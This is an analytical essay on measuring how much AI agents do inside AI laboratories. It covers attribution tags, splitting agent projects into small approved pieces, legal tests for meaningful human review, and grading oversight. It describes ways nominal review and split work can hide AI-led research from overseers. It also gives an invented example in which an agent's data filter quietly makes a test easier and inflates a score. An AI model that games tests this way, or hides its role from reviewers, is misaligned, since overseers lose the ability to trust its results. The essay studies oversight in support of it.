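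Linux Stans reports that some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew about it and kept quiet, partly for fear of a backlash against LLM users. According to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, the kernel's guidance also let maintainers (the developers who decide what goes into each part of the kernel) give tool-assisted patches lower priority or reject them without detailed review. A contributor who disclosed could therefore wait longer for a review than one who didn't. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches, so even a disclosed patch could end up without one.

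In a thread titled *Documentation* on the Linux kernel mailing list, one developer called the data from the tag "flawed at best" and wanted to stop requiring it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas and that reviewers wanted to know whether contributors were using an LLM. He wrote that if somebody lied about it, "that's on them."

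At their annual meeting in October 2026, the maintainers agreed to drop the tag. The current Linux kernel documentation keeps the ban on sign-offs by agents and the duty to review, but no longer mentions the tag. Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about. According to LWN's report of the meeting, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the suggestion was to put this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Cover letters usually stay out of Git's history, so even if a reviewer learns that an agent wrote a patch, someone who later counts commits probably won't.

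This may be a sensible tradeoff for the kernel, since reviewers learned little from a tag that most people ignored. But it makes AI's share harder to measure, because even the bad data established a minimum of about 10%.

### Recording the agent's work as it happens

The kernel depended on contributors to remember the tag and be willing to use it. A coding tool could instead write the record automatically as it produces the code. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a draft standard for this. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for recording AI and human contributions, including which model was involved and the conversation that led to the code. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by another maker of coding agents, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the supporters. Cognition describes the idea, in what it acknowledges are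 simplified terms, as a standard way to save the prompts with every commit.

The saved conversation may be more useful than the line counts, because a reader can see how much the engineer directed the agent. She might have typed "make the tests pass" and left the rest to the agent, or she might have spent forty messages arguing about the design.

Existing tools suggest what such records would contain. *agentdiff*, a small open-source program, attaches to coding agents and saves the agent's name, the model, part of the prompt and the exact range of lines for each commit. It adds a digital signature so that later tampering can be detected. The signature doesn't help when no record was made, which could happen when a developer copies code from a chat window, since the program attaches only to coding agents, or uses an agent on a machine where it isn't installed. *agent-trace CLI*, which follows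 Cursor's format, keeps its records on the developer's machine by default and adds nothing to the shared codebase, so outsiders can't see the records until the developer shares them.

AI developers are in a better position than the kernel, which takes patches from thousands of people using whatever tools they like. A company can require its staff to use tools that keep records. If it runs its own model, it could also compare merged code with the model's output, which would catch much of the pasted code. Anthropic's gaps suggest that this is harder than it sounds, or that nobody has yet had a strong reason to close them.

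Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet's patch, suggested a simpler improvement. He had been getting an agent to note in the kernel's tag how he had used it, such as "design, codegen, tests". Such notes come closer than any author field to recording who devised the change. But the agent writes the note about its own role, and the person submitting the patch can delete it.

Other measures don't involve commits. The fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues propose include the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power, the share of research spending that goes on capital, and how researchers spend their time. Putting an engineer's name on an agent's commit changes none of these. They are less direct than a share of code, and Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric is enough, but a company would need to explain why its commits looked mostly human while its computing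 bill rose sharply and its research staff shrank.

### Why only people sign

The argument for naming only people as authors is that an agent can't be held responsible for its work. Nobody can sue it, fire it, or hold it to a promise to fix the code next year. Listing it as a co-author may suggest that it shares the blame, which could help an engineer who didn't read the code avoid responsibility.

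Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, takes a related view. In October 2026, the developer Laurent Pinchart argued that the kernel still needed some way to set expectations about AI-assisted patches. Torvalds sarcastically told him to stop using compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, and to write his code in assembler, a much more laborious way of writing nearly the same instructions by hand. Linux Stans explains that the reply reflected Torvalds's view that contributors must understand what they submit, whatever tools they used.

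Comparing an agent to a compiler works for responsibility, since a programmer answers for her program whether or not a compiler was involved, but it doesn't work for authorship. Git normally stores the code the programmer gave to the compiler, so anyone can read her contribution. With an agent, Git stores the agent's output, and the programmer's contribution, the prompt, usually disappears.

A commit can name the person accountable for the work on one line and the tool that produced it on another. The Linux kernel project asked for both from version 7.0 until October 2026, when it dropped the tool tag because people weren't using it, not because it weakened anyone's sign-off. In Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, one draft resolution described by LWN combined an "[AI-Generated]" label with full accountability for the contributor. Debian voted in August to make disclosure optional,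 according to TNW.

Copyright is another reason to keep the second line. LPAR notes that the US Copyright Office asks applicants whose work includes AI-generated text to claim only the human-authored portions, which is difficult if nobody recorded what people wrote. LPAR's further claim that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable in America seems too strong, since people wrote much of the kernel before LLMs existed, and LPAR concedes that the law is unsettled.

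At the October meeting Thomas Gleixner, another kernel developer, half-joked that the project should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead. This would be a decent counting rule for a company reporting its AI share. If every unlabelled commit counted as AI work, a lost tag would raise the reported share instead of lowering it, and a company that wanted a low figure would have a reason to fix its records. But its engineers would also have a reason to claim an agent's work as their own, so the label would need some supporting evidence.

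## Agent work split into pieces that a person approves one at a time

A laboratory could correctly record which lines its agents wrote and still undercount the work those agents led. The levels on Epoch's scale depend on how much a person directed or supervised the work, so someone has to decide which piece of work a level applies to. Suppose an agent plans a project, carries it out over two days and submits it as thirty small changes. If engineers examine and approve each change, the log will contain thirty cases of people and AI working together, whereas the project rated as a whole would be one case of AI leading.

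### Thirty pieces

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a model has become worse at long coding problems, and to fix it. The agent decides that the training data is at fault. It designs an experiment that compares two ways of filtering the data, writes 6,000 lines of code for it, and submits them as 30 pull requests of 200 lines each. Reviewers spend 30 minutes on each pull request, or 15 hours in total, a rate of 400 lines an hour. If the laboratory treats any review slower than 500 lines an hour as in-depth, all 30 reviews count as in-depth.

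The reviewers may be conscientious. They find bugs, ask for clearer names and make the agent rewrite a function. But each reviewer decides only whether 200 lines of code do what their description says. Nobody decides whether it was right to suspect the data, whether comparing two filters could answer the engineer's question, or whether the answer was worth the computing time, because none of the 30 pull requests presents those choices for approval.

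Some faults also come from how the pieces combine. Suppose the fourth piece drops very long files from the data because they are slow to process, and the nineteenth builds the test set from whatever files remain. Each looks reasonable on its own, but together they remove the long problems from the test, and the model's score goes up because the test got easier. If ten people each review three of the 30 pieces, assigned at random, the chance that one of them sees both is 2 in 29, or about 7%.

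A single reviewer who read all thirty pieces would do better. Fifteen hours with the code would teach her a lot about the project, and she might question the design by the tenth piece, so approval in pieces doesn't prove that nobody judged the whole. But by the tenth piece the team has merged nine, and rejecting the design means undoing work she has already accepted. Refusing is easiest at the first piece, when she knows least about where the project is going.

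### Small changes are good practice

Software teams recommended small changes long before coding agents existed. A reviewer can keep 200 lines in her head, and if something breaks, the team can undo one piece and keep the others. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to put each logical change in its own patch and to check that the kernel still builds after each one. A single 6,000-line pull request would probably get a worse review than the same code split into thirty pieces, since few people read that much code attentively at once.

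Splitting by itself is therefore not evidence of evasion. An agent may split its work only because the team's written instructions tell it to keep changes short. A metric that penalised splitting would give a cleaner statistic but push teams towards changes that nobody can review properly. There is also little sign that AI work generally arrives in smaller pieces. At the business software company that He and colleagues studied, the median change got longer as agents took over the writing, though the company had no reporting rule to evade.

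Kernel developers also number the patches in a series ("3/30") and send a cover letter that describes the entire project, so a reviewer can object to the plan before reading any code. A company could ask its agents to do the same, but a metric that counts patches would still count a 30-patch project as thirty.

### What splitting does to the share

Suppose the laboratory's other work that month is 100 changes of 100 lines each, 40 of them AI-led and 60 collaborative. There are three ways to count the agent's project.

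| How the laboratory enters the project | AI-led share of items | AI-led share of lines |
|---|---|---|
| One AI-led project | 41 of 101 (41%) | 10,000 of 16,000 (63%) |
| 30 AI-led pieces | 70 of 130 (54%) | 10,000 of 16,000 (63%) |
| 30 collaborative pieces | 40 of 130 (31%) | 4,000 of 16,000 (25%) |

Splitting can change both the project's weight and its label. If the pieces keep the AI-led label, the AI-led share rises from 41% to 54%, because one project now counts thirty times. If the reviews cause the pieces to be labelled as collaboration, the share falls to 31%. Counting lines gives the project the same weight whether or not it is split, so the first two rows agree. But it makes the label matter more, because the project accounts for 6,000 of the month's 16,000 lines.

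Published measures use larger units than a pull request. Anthropic's index rates research and development tasks, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI* (2026). In its task list, Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. It also went into more detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a recipe for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. Epoch AI acknowledges that other levels of detail are possible.

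Epoch's approach makes sense for forecasting, since a single rating for a task that is half automated and half untouched would mean little. But an agent's project can span many tasks on the list. In the example, the agent chose the hypothesis, designed the experiment, wrote the code and judged the result. A rater will find plenty of evidence about the code, but the choice of hypothesis, which required taste, may have left only a sentence in the agent's transcript.

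Rating tasks separately is most likely to hide an AI system's autonomy at the top of the scale. Mint describes an AI system at AL5 as able to identify a problem, work out what needs doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. A rater who considers these tasks one at a time can find that a person approved something in each and miss that a single agent did them all. Anthropic's index may avoid some of this problem because it draws on Slack, where staff probably discuss projects more often than individual pull requests.

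OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Each of the thirty pieces is a well-defined task that a person accepted. But if the agent defined the tasks, it was closer to a researcher than to an intern, and a list of completed tasks wouldn't show this.

Surveys of staff have the same problem. In its review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how staff used Claude provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing and the granularity of the questions. Granularity matters because an engineer can truthfully answer both that Claude could not replace her and that it could do each task she did that day.

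The human share of the work depends on the unit used to measure it. Raj reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. If each agent decision counted as one unit of work, people's share would round to zero even if they directed every project closely. Counting hours of human work would make their share look large. Anthropic's essay on its own use of AI, in a passage that the link blog skybrian reproduces, considers the possibility that people spend most of their working hours setting direction, even though this is less than a tenth of the work and Claude does the rest.

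### Putting the pieces back together

The obvious remedy is to let engineers review in small pieces and to regroup the pieces before counting them, but deciding which pieces belong together is hard.

Grouping pieces by the prompt that led to them is the most mechanical option. It needs a stored link from each commit, through the agent's session, to the last thing a person asked for. Tools that follow Cursor's draft standard could supply that link if they keep the conversation. All thirty pieces in the example came from one request, so they become one project. But if an engineer types "next" after every piece, there are thirty prompts, and the same work becomes thirty projects. A laboratory could discount prompts that add no information, but someone would have to judge which ones those are. A standing instruction such as "keep the training pipeline healthy" would also be a problem, because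 it would merge months of unrelated repairs into one project.

Grouping by session is worse, because a session can be very short. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further review, which Business Today reports is one or two in every 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or ten to twenty an hour for each of the 30,000 agents working at any one time on the company's most-used platform. The estimate is rough, since the monitoring may cover other platforms too, but a two-day project could easily span hundreds of transcripts. When one agent starts others, the records also need to show which agent started which. Anthropic probably has some of this information already, since Mint reports that its monitoring is meant to catch behaviour that builds up gradually across several agents.

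Grouping the pieces by shared goal comes closest to showing who led the project, which is what outsiders want to know. Many teams already record goals in tickets, which are entries in a task-tracking system that commits can refer to. But one goal often sits inside another. Fixing the data filter serves the goal of better scores on long coding problems, which serves the goal of a better model, and at that level the whole company has one project. Whoever writes the tickets chooses the level, and in an automated laboratory that may be an agent.

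For research, the experiment is a more natural unit because it has a question, a set of runs and a result. The laboratory would need to record who posed the question and who read the result, and link each run to the code it used. This rule would catch the agent's project in the example, including the test set that got easier, because anyone who looked at the whole experiment would see both the filter and the test. The rule is less useful for engineering, where code that loads data may serve hundreds of experiments and belong to none of them. An agent can also launch a thousand short runs that differ in one setting, which one laboratory might log as a thousand experiments and another as one.

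Releases are the hardest to manipulate, since there are few of them and outsiders can see most of them. But they are nearly useless for separating human work from AI work. A single version of the Linux kernel contains thousands of commits, and the only accurate label for all of them together would be "people and AI". Releases are more useful for setting the period over which a laboratory adds up its projects.

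All of these rules are harder to apply when many people and agents contribute. If two engineers designed an experiment, five agents ran it and a third engineer rewrote the analysis, the regrouped project still needs a label. Auditors face a similar problem when several firms share an audit, and their rules require the lead auditor to do enough of the work to report on the whole. A laboratory could set a similar minimum for the human share of a project, or it could label the planning, execution and interpretation separately. Separate labels would be more informative, but they would partly undo the regrouping.

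According to The Indian Express, METR found that human researchers remain in control at Anthropic and that much of the speed-up comes from using AI as a research assistant. If so, projects like the one in the example are probably a minority there now. METR also saw some signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", and the grouping rule will matter more as that happens.

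### Cash deposits

American law has dealt with divided transactions for decades, with different rules for cash and tax. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a law firm's guide, explains that splitting a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report is illegal "structuring". The statute, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to people who act "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements".

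Whether a series of deposits is illegal therefore depends on its purpose. A shopkeeper can legally deposit $9,000 on each of three days because that is what she took in, but dividing $27,000 into the same three deposits to avoid a report is a crime, even though the bank's records could look identical.

The cash rule is comparable to reporting AI's share in one respect, in that both exist to keep the government informed and splitting defeats both by removing information. But a purpose test would rarely catch anything in a codebase, because every engineer who splits a change has a legitimate reason to do so. Sometimes the agent will have chosen the split itself, after a person told it to keep changes short for readability.

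An investigator might still find signs of intent. If a law exempted changes under 200 lines, a sudden cluster of 195-line changes would be suspicious, as would a laboratory that began splitting its projects in the month a cap took effect. Such evidence would help to punish deliberate splitting, but it wouldn't correct the share for innocent splitting, which can distort it just as much.

Banking rules also require a bank to add together cash transactions that it knows are by or for the same person on the same business day, and to report them if they total more than $10,000, whatever the customer intended.

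### Steps in a tax plan

American courts developed the step-transaction doctrine from Supreme Court decisions of the 1930s. It lets them tax several formally separate steps as one transaction. The Tax Adviser quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from A to D and stops at B and C for the tax advantages. In such a case, courts "are not bound by the twisted path taken by the taxpayer".

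Courts have used three tests to decide whether to join the steps. The definitions below follow Golding Lawyers' *Step Transaction Doctrine Explained*, and the last column applies each test to the agent's thirty pieces.

| Test | Courts join the steps if | The thirty pieces |
|---|---|---|
| End result | Each step was part of reaching one final result | One project, if the agent planned them together |
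| Mutual interdependence | The earlier step would have been empty without the later one | One project, minus any piece that is useful alone |
| Binding commitment | The first step came with a commitment to take the later one | Thirty pieces, since the laboratory could have stopped at any point |

The binding-commitment test doesn't help here, because nobody signs a contract to merge the next pull request. The Tax Adviser notes that courts have seldom applied it in tax cases. The end-result test requires only an intention to reach D, which is easier to establish than an intention to evade. That intention may be even easier to establish with agents, because Claude often lays out a plan before it starts, and a saved plan listing all thirty pieces would be nearly conclusive evidence.

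The interdependence test depends most on how the pieces relate to each other and least on what anyone was thinking. Wood LLP, a tax law firm, describes the test as whether one step would have been "fruitless without the others". In the example, the code that launches the runs would be pointless without the code that scores them. If four of the agent's thirty pieces were fixes for unrelated bugs, those fixes would count as four separate small changes, and the other 26 pieces would count as one project.

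The U.S. Tax Court case *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* shows a limit of this test. The owners had sold three parcels of land to a conservation charity below market value and claimed charitable deductions. The tax authority argued that the three transfers were interdependent. The court disagreed and allowed the deductions, because the charity was free to buy any one of the parcels without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided.

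A laboratory could use this argument to claim that it might have merged any of the thirty pieces alone. Kernel-style discipline supports the claim, since every patch has to leave the code working. But a piece that works without the others may not be worth having without them. Each of Klauer's parcels was land that the charity might want by itself, whereas the code for half an experiment is mostly useless.

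Wood LLP adds that courts and the tax authority have long considered the time between steps. That test would readily group an agent's changes together, because an agent can produce in a day a series of changes that a person would spread over two months. A laboratory could weaken the inference that the changes belong together by merging them slowly, but this would delay its work.

### Which approach suits a published figure

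The tax approach suits a disclosure metric better, because readers want to know who led the work, and that doesn't depend on why somebody divided it. But judges apply the tax doctrine after the fact, one case at a time and with a choice of tests, while a laboratory may have to classify thousands of changes every month. The cash rules suggest a solution. A fixed rule, such as grouping changes by the prompt that started them, could settle most cases, as the daily total does for deposits, and a ban on splitting work to lower the reported figure could deal with deliberate evasion.

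Someone outside the company could then apply the interdependence test to a sample. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams'. Their job includes monitoring the published metrics, so they could trace a few hundred merged changes back to their projects and calculate how much regrouping changes the share.

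If an evaluator sampled changes at random from the month in the table, about 23% of her sample would come from the agent's project, although it is only one of 101 projects. To estimate the agent's share of projects, she would have to divide each sampled change's weight by the number of pieces in its project, so she would need to find all the pieces.

Confidentiality needn't prevent evaluators from publishing the result. When METR assessed Anthropic's rate of progress, the company could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Evaluators who regrouped a laboratory's work would need to publish even less, only one percentage by piece and one by project, and neither would reveal what the projects were.

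## What a review must contain to count as human involvement

An evaluator who traces thirty merged changes to one project still has to decide whether the people who approved the changes took a real part in it. European courts and regulators have dealt with a similar question about decisions such as dismissals, because a company has extra legal duties when a machine makes such a decision alone.

### Decisions a machine makes alone

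Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts companies' use of solely automated processing to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In April 2021, a Dutch court applied the article to drivers in the UK and ordered Uber to take them back, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The UK kept its own version of the article after leaving the EU. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in Britain, lists the accompanying rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

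The article covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, which gives companies a reason to add a person to the process, however briefly. Under EU regulators' guidelines, which Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) restates in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, oversight must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how much people were involved and at what stage.

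Thomas Helbing, a lawyer, argues in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that a decision counts as only partly automated when a person has the power to review the machine's result on its merits and change it, and actually uses that power. In his view, it doesn't matter at what stage this happens, and having trained or programmed the system doesn't count. By the same reasoning, building a coding agent or writing its standing instructions would not count as reviewing the experiments it ran.

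According to Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 broadly in its 2023 decision on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. This reading brings more decisions under the article, so a purely formal human step is probably less useful to a company than before.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

On 4 April 2023 (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023), Uber drivers won an appeal that depended partly on whether human review had been real. According to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, it was one of three linked judgments on claims against Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola Cabs, over algorithms that managed, fined and sacked workers. Uber said that staff on its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a signal of possible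 fraud. The lower court had accepted Uber's argument about human reviewers, but the appeal court rejected it and found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

The court looked for evidence of what the reviewers had done. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. Uber had claimed human involvement but couldn't show it, so the court treated the decisions as solely automated without having to prove that nobody in Kraków ever looked at a file.

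A laboratory in Uber's position would need to show specific cases, such as an experiment that a reviewer sent back because the comparison was unfair, with a record of what the agent changed. A policy that people review every experiment would not be enough. Having no such cases would count less against the laboratory than it did against Uber if the laboratory's agents made very few mistakes, but the laboratory would have to show that too.

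Eurofound also reports that the court didn't let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the algorithm's decisions. AI developers cite commercial sensitivity when they redact evidence about automation, but the comparison is limited because the drivers had a legal right to information about decisions that affected them, and Article 22 gives outsiders no such right to a laboratory's research records.

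### Two tests in one British law

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but it told decision-makers to consider, among other things, how far a decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. It also let the minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, listing cases in which involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for such regulations.

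The intelligence services have a looser test. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision".

These two tests give different results for the engineer who approves an agent's overnight log without opening it. The decision was not entirely automated under the intelligence-services wording, because she had the opportunity to reject the log, but it was solely automated under the general wording, because her involvement was hardly meaningful. Epoch AI's and Mint's descriptions of the top automation level, AL5, differ in the same way. A laboratory that publishes the share of its work at AL5 should therefore state whether it counts the opportunity to intervene as human involvement, or only a person's use of that opportunity.

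### California's three requirements

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) gives the most specific definition. Under its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business counts as using automated decision technology if the technology's output replaces human decision-making, or if the business uses that output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

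The CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises criticism of the definition from both directions, along with the agency's replies. An earlier draft had covered technology that "substantially facilitated" human decisions, and critics said the narrower final wording would exempt a business if a person had even "glancing involvement". They wanted the rule to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, and warned of automation bias. Some also claimed that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. A legal limit on AI's share of research might provoke much the same behaviour as they alleged.

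The agency replied that a business can't exempt itself from the rules by self-certifying, because the standard concerns what the reviewer does. It added that analysing an output includes spending the time and resources the analysis requires.

Business groups objected that nobody could review all "relevant" information. One proposal was to require that the reviewer be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, instead of requiring her to review each result. The agency refused to change the wording but said that the reviewer doesn't have to look at everything.

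The agency is right that a glance doesn't meet the definition as written. But a business decides, at least at first, whether its own reviewers do enough, and the agency can correct that decision only by investigating. Under the business groups' version, an equipped reviewer who read nothing would have counted as human involvement, so the rule would have been nearly useless against nominal review.

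### From drivers to experiments

The European, British and Californian rules differ in detail but share, or nearly share, four elements. The UK statute uses only the word "meaningful", which LOTI expands to "timely, meaningful, and competent".

| Element | In a decision about a person | In an agent's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can interpret the score or recommendation | Can judge the design, the code and the statistics |
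| Authority | Can reverse the dismissal | Can reject the conclusion, not just a piece of code |
| Information | Sees the facts of the case, not only the score | Sees the data, the settings and the runs the agent left out |
| Actual consideration | Weighs those facts before deciding | Works out whether the result supports the conclusion |

Competence matters as much in research but is harder to find. Somebody who reviews a fraud alert needs to understand the alert and the driver's account. Somebody who reviews an experiment may need to understand a training pipeline, a test set and a statistical comparison, and a good programmer may be poor at statistics. Chan and colleagues add that automated research could become harder for people to follow, for example if it relies on new mathematics. A laboratory would do better to record which parts of the work a reviewer was competent to judge than to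 rely on her job title.

The requirement that a reviewer have authority is easy to apply to research, but it does little to distinguish real review from nominal review, because almost anyone asked to approve a pull request can refuse it. Every tester in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment could refuse the dangerous command, and most didn't. The scope of the authority matters more. A reviewer who can reject one of thirty pieces of work, but not the hypothesis behind them, has no authority over the research decision.

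The file on a driver may be thin and lack his own account, whereas an AI agent produces far more records than anyone can read, including, as Chan and colleagues note, extensive logs and intermediate outputs. The reviewer usually sees a summary that the agent chose. Suppose the agent tried 40 changes to a model, none of which helped, and tested each at the usual 5% significance threshold. There is an 87% chance that at least one would look like an improvement. If the agent reports only that one, a competent reviewer with full authority could study the report for an hour and still approve a false result, so she needs to know that there were 40 attempts.

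Actual consideration is the hardest element to verify in both settings, but it is easier to verify in research. The Amsterdam court looked for conversations with drivers because a conversation could bring in facts that the algorithm didn't have, but nobody can rerun a dismissal to find out whether the driver committed fraud. A researcher can get new facts by running the experiment again, and so can an outsider months later.

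Nominal review in research also has no one to complain about it. The Uber case reached court because drivers lost their accounts and had a right to challenge the decision. When an engineer approves an experiment she hasn't read, nobody outside the laboratory suffers a comparable loss at the time. Any fault may surface much later, if at all, and the people it harms probably won't know which approval let it through, so someone would have to look for nominal review deliberately.

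Even where the legal test carries over well, it only sets a minimum. A decision that passes is "not solely automated", but the person may have contributed 2% of it or 98%. On Epoch AI's scale, the test could help separate AL5 from AL4. It can't justify moving work from AL4 to AL3, because AL3 requires close direction.

### What developers could record about review

Chan and colleagues count a person as overseeing AI research only to the extent that she understands the process and exercises informed control over it. For one of their fourteen metrics, a company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as pull requests, data analyses and logs of monitored training runs. It would record whether and how a person reviewed each item, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before production or afterwards.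 It would then compare defects across levels of oversight.

The comparison needs care, as an invented example shows.

| Review recorded | Items | Defects found in review | Defects found later | Known defects that review caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick glance | 200 | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Detailed audit | 60 | 6 | 2 | 75% |

The share of defects caught, in the last column, is more useful than the rate of known defects. The audited work has a higher rate, with 8 defects in 60 items (13%) against 12 in 200 (6%), but auditors find more of the defects that exist, and a sensible laboratory sends them its riskiest work. The share caught would also reveal relabelling. If the laboratory described half of its glances as audits, and those glances had a proportionate number of the defects, the audit row would have 7 defects caught and 7 found later. The share caught would fall from 75% to 50%, even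 though the real audits had not changed.

Chan and colleagues rate this metric as harder to implement than the others they recommend for tracking oversight. People can mostly agree on what counts as a defect in code, but they may disagree about a flaw in a scientific paper, which may come to light only long after publication. Later checks may also catch human errors more reliably than AI ones. Companies might define human review differently too, with one counting a quick glance and another only a detailed audit, so their figures wouldn't be comparable. This last difficulty is the most serious for nominal review, because a company discloses very little by publishing a defect rate for "reviewed" work without defining "reviewed".

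Another metric in the set is a permission list, which states what AI systems may do and what human approval each action needs. The actions might include changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. A company has to make most of these choices anyway, so writing them down takes little extra work. The list would also identify work that no person has to approve, which an evaluator could check first for AL5.

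A permission list records a company's policy, which may differ from its practice. Chan and colleagues warn that managers might grant exceptions easily, or that human approval "could be perfunctory". An entry such as "production code: one human approval" can be met whether the reviewer reads the code carefully or not at all. The company could instead specify the review it requires, such as "someone on the team that owns the code reads the change in full". An evaluator could then check a sample of approvals against that requirement.

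For the biggest decisions, such as launching a training run, Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey that could be built into the existing sign-off. Staff would describe their oversight and tick what AI had done. One option is that AI made recommendations which people "adopted without significant modification". Answers given at the time of the decision are probably more accurate than an account written for an auditor a year later.

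### Rules for AI research itself

The data-protection rules do not cover most AI research, since a change to a training pipeline is not a decision about a person. Rules written for AI developers are less specific about oversight. Chan and colleagues quote a clause of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act that requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The clause sets no minimum amount of human review, so a developer could comply by describing an approval process without stating what the approvers read.

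Companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds by what the models can do. OpenAI rates a model "High" for AI self-improvement if its impact is like giving each of the company's 2024 researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly speed up AI development. A company can't get below these thresholds by adding nominal reviewers, as it could with a limit on AI's share of the work. But the thresholds don't measure whether anyone understands the research that the models produce.

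Chan and colleagues (2026) left "whether and how to impose human oversight requirements" to future work, and Epoch AI's levels don't specify what approval requires. The evaluators Anthropic plans to embed could test a definition of human involvement on real projects, but they would first need to agree on one with the company.

### Four grades of review

Combining the legal tests with Chan and colleagues' distinction between a glance and an audit gives a simple scale, though it is not an established standard.

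| Grade | What the reviewer did | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Let the work through, perhaps after a glance | Chan and colleagues' perfunctory approval |
| Read in full | Read the code, settings and results, including the runs left out | California's "review and analyze"; the AEPD's relevant data |
| Checked | Reran the work, or reproduced it independently | The audit in Chan and colleagues; the Uber court's search for independent contact |
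| Altered in substance | Changed the design, the analysis or the conclusion | Helbing's requirement that the reviewer use her power |

Suppose the agent running the data-filtering experiment reports that one filter raised the model's score on long coding problems from 41% to 49%. The gain is false, because the agent's filtering made the test easier.

A reviewer who only approves the experiment reads the summary, likes the eight-point gain and might be done in ten minutes. If she reads the experiment in full, she spends about 15 hours on the code and has a fair chance of noticing that the long problems are missing from the test set.

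If the reviewer reruns the agent's code, she gets 49% again, because the fault is in the code. For this fault, rerunning is a weaker check than reading, even though it ranks higher on the scale. If she builds her own test from the original files, she finds that the filter makes no difference. The laboratory should record whether she reran the agent's test or built her own, because "checked" could mean either.

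The review reaches the top grade if she replaces the test and changes the conclusion to "the filter doesn't help". Even then, the agent chose the hypothesis, wrote nearly all the code and ran the experiment. Since her correction decided the outcome, a fair description might be an AI-led project with a human correction. It would be just as misleading to call the whole project human as to leave out her correction.

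The top grade measures a review's effect, while the other three measure its depth. If the experiment had been sound, a reviewer who reproduced it independently and changed nothing would have done as good a job as one who found a fault. A scale that rewards only changes would encourage reviewers to make unnecessary ones, and would give a high grade to someone who changed the conclusion on a hunch without reading anything. It is better to record depth and effect separately, so that the sound experiment is recorded as "reproduced, unchanged" and the faulty one as "reproduced, conclusion reversed".

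Large projects need one more rule, because a reviewer may reproduce the statistics but merely approve the choice of data. The cautious option is to give the project the lowest grade among the parts that its conclusion depends on. That would be harsh on a project with one neglected step, but it would prevent a project from earning a high grade for thirty careful readings of code when nobody had assessed the experiment.

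### Cost, judgement and better machines

Deep review takes a lot of time from people who have little to spare. According to National Law Review, California's test is likely to push the work onto relatively senior staff, since the reviewer must have real authority. The same would be true in a laboratory. If it ran 200 experiments a month like the one above, reading them all in full would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 19 people working full-time.

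A laboratory can grade its reviews honestly without making them deeper. Out of 200 experiments, it can mark 180 as "approved", which takes almost no time, and choose the other 20 at random for full reading, which takes about 300 hours. If 10 of the 200 have a serious fault, the sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one. That is too low to protect against a fault that could cause a disaster, so dangerous work still needs full review. Over several months, though, the samples would give a usable estimate of the fault rate. The time that deep review takes becomes a real problem mainly if a law limits the share of AI-led work and lets deep review lower that share.

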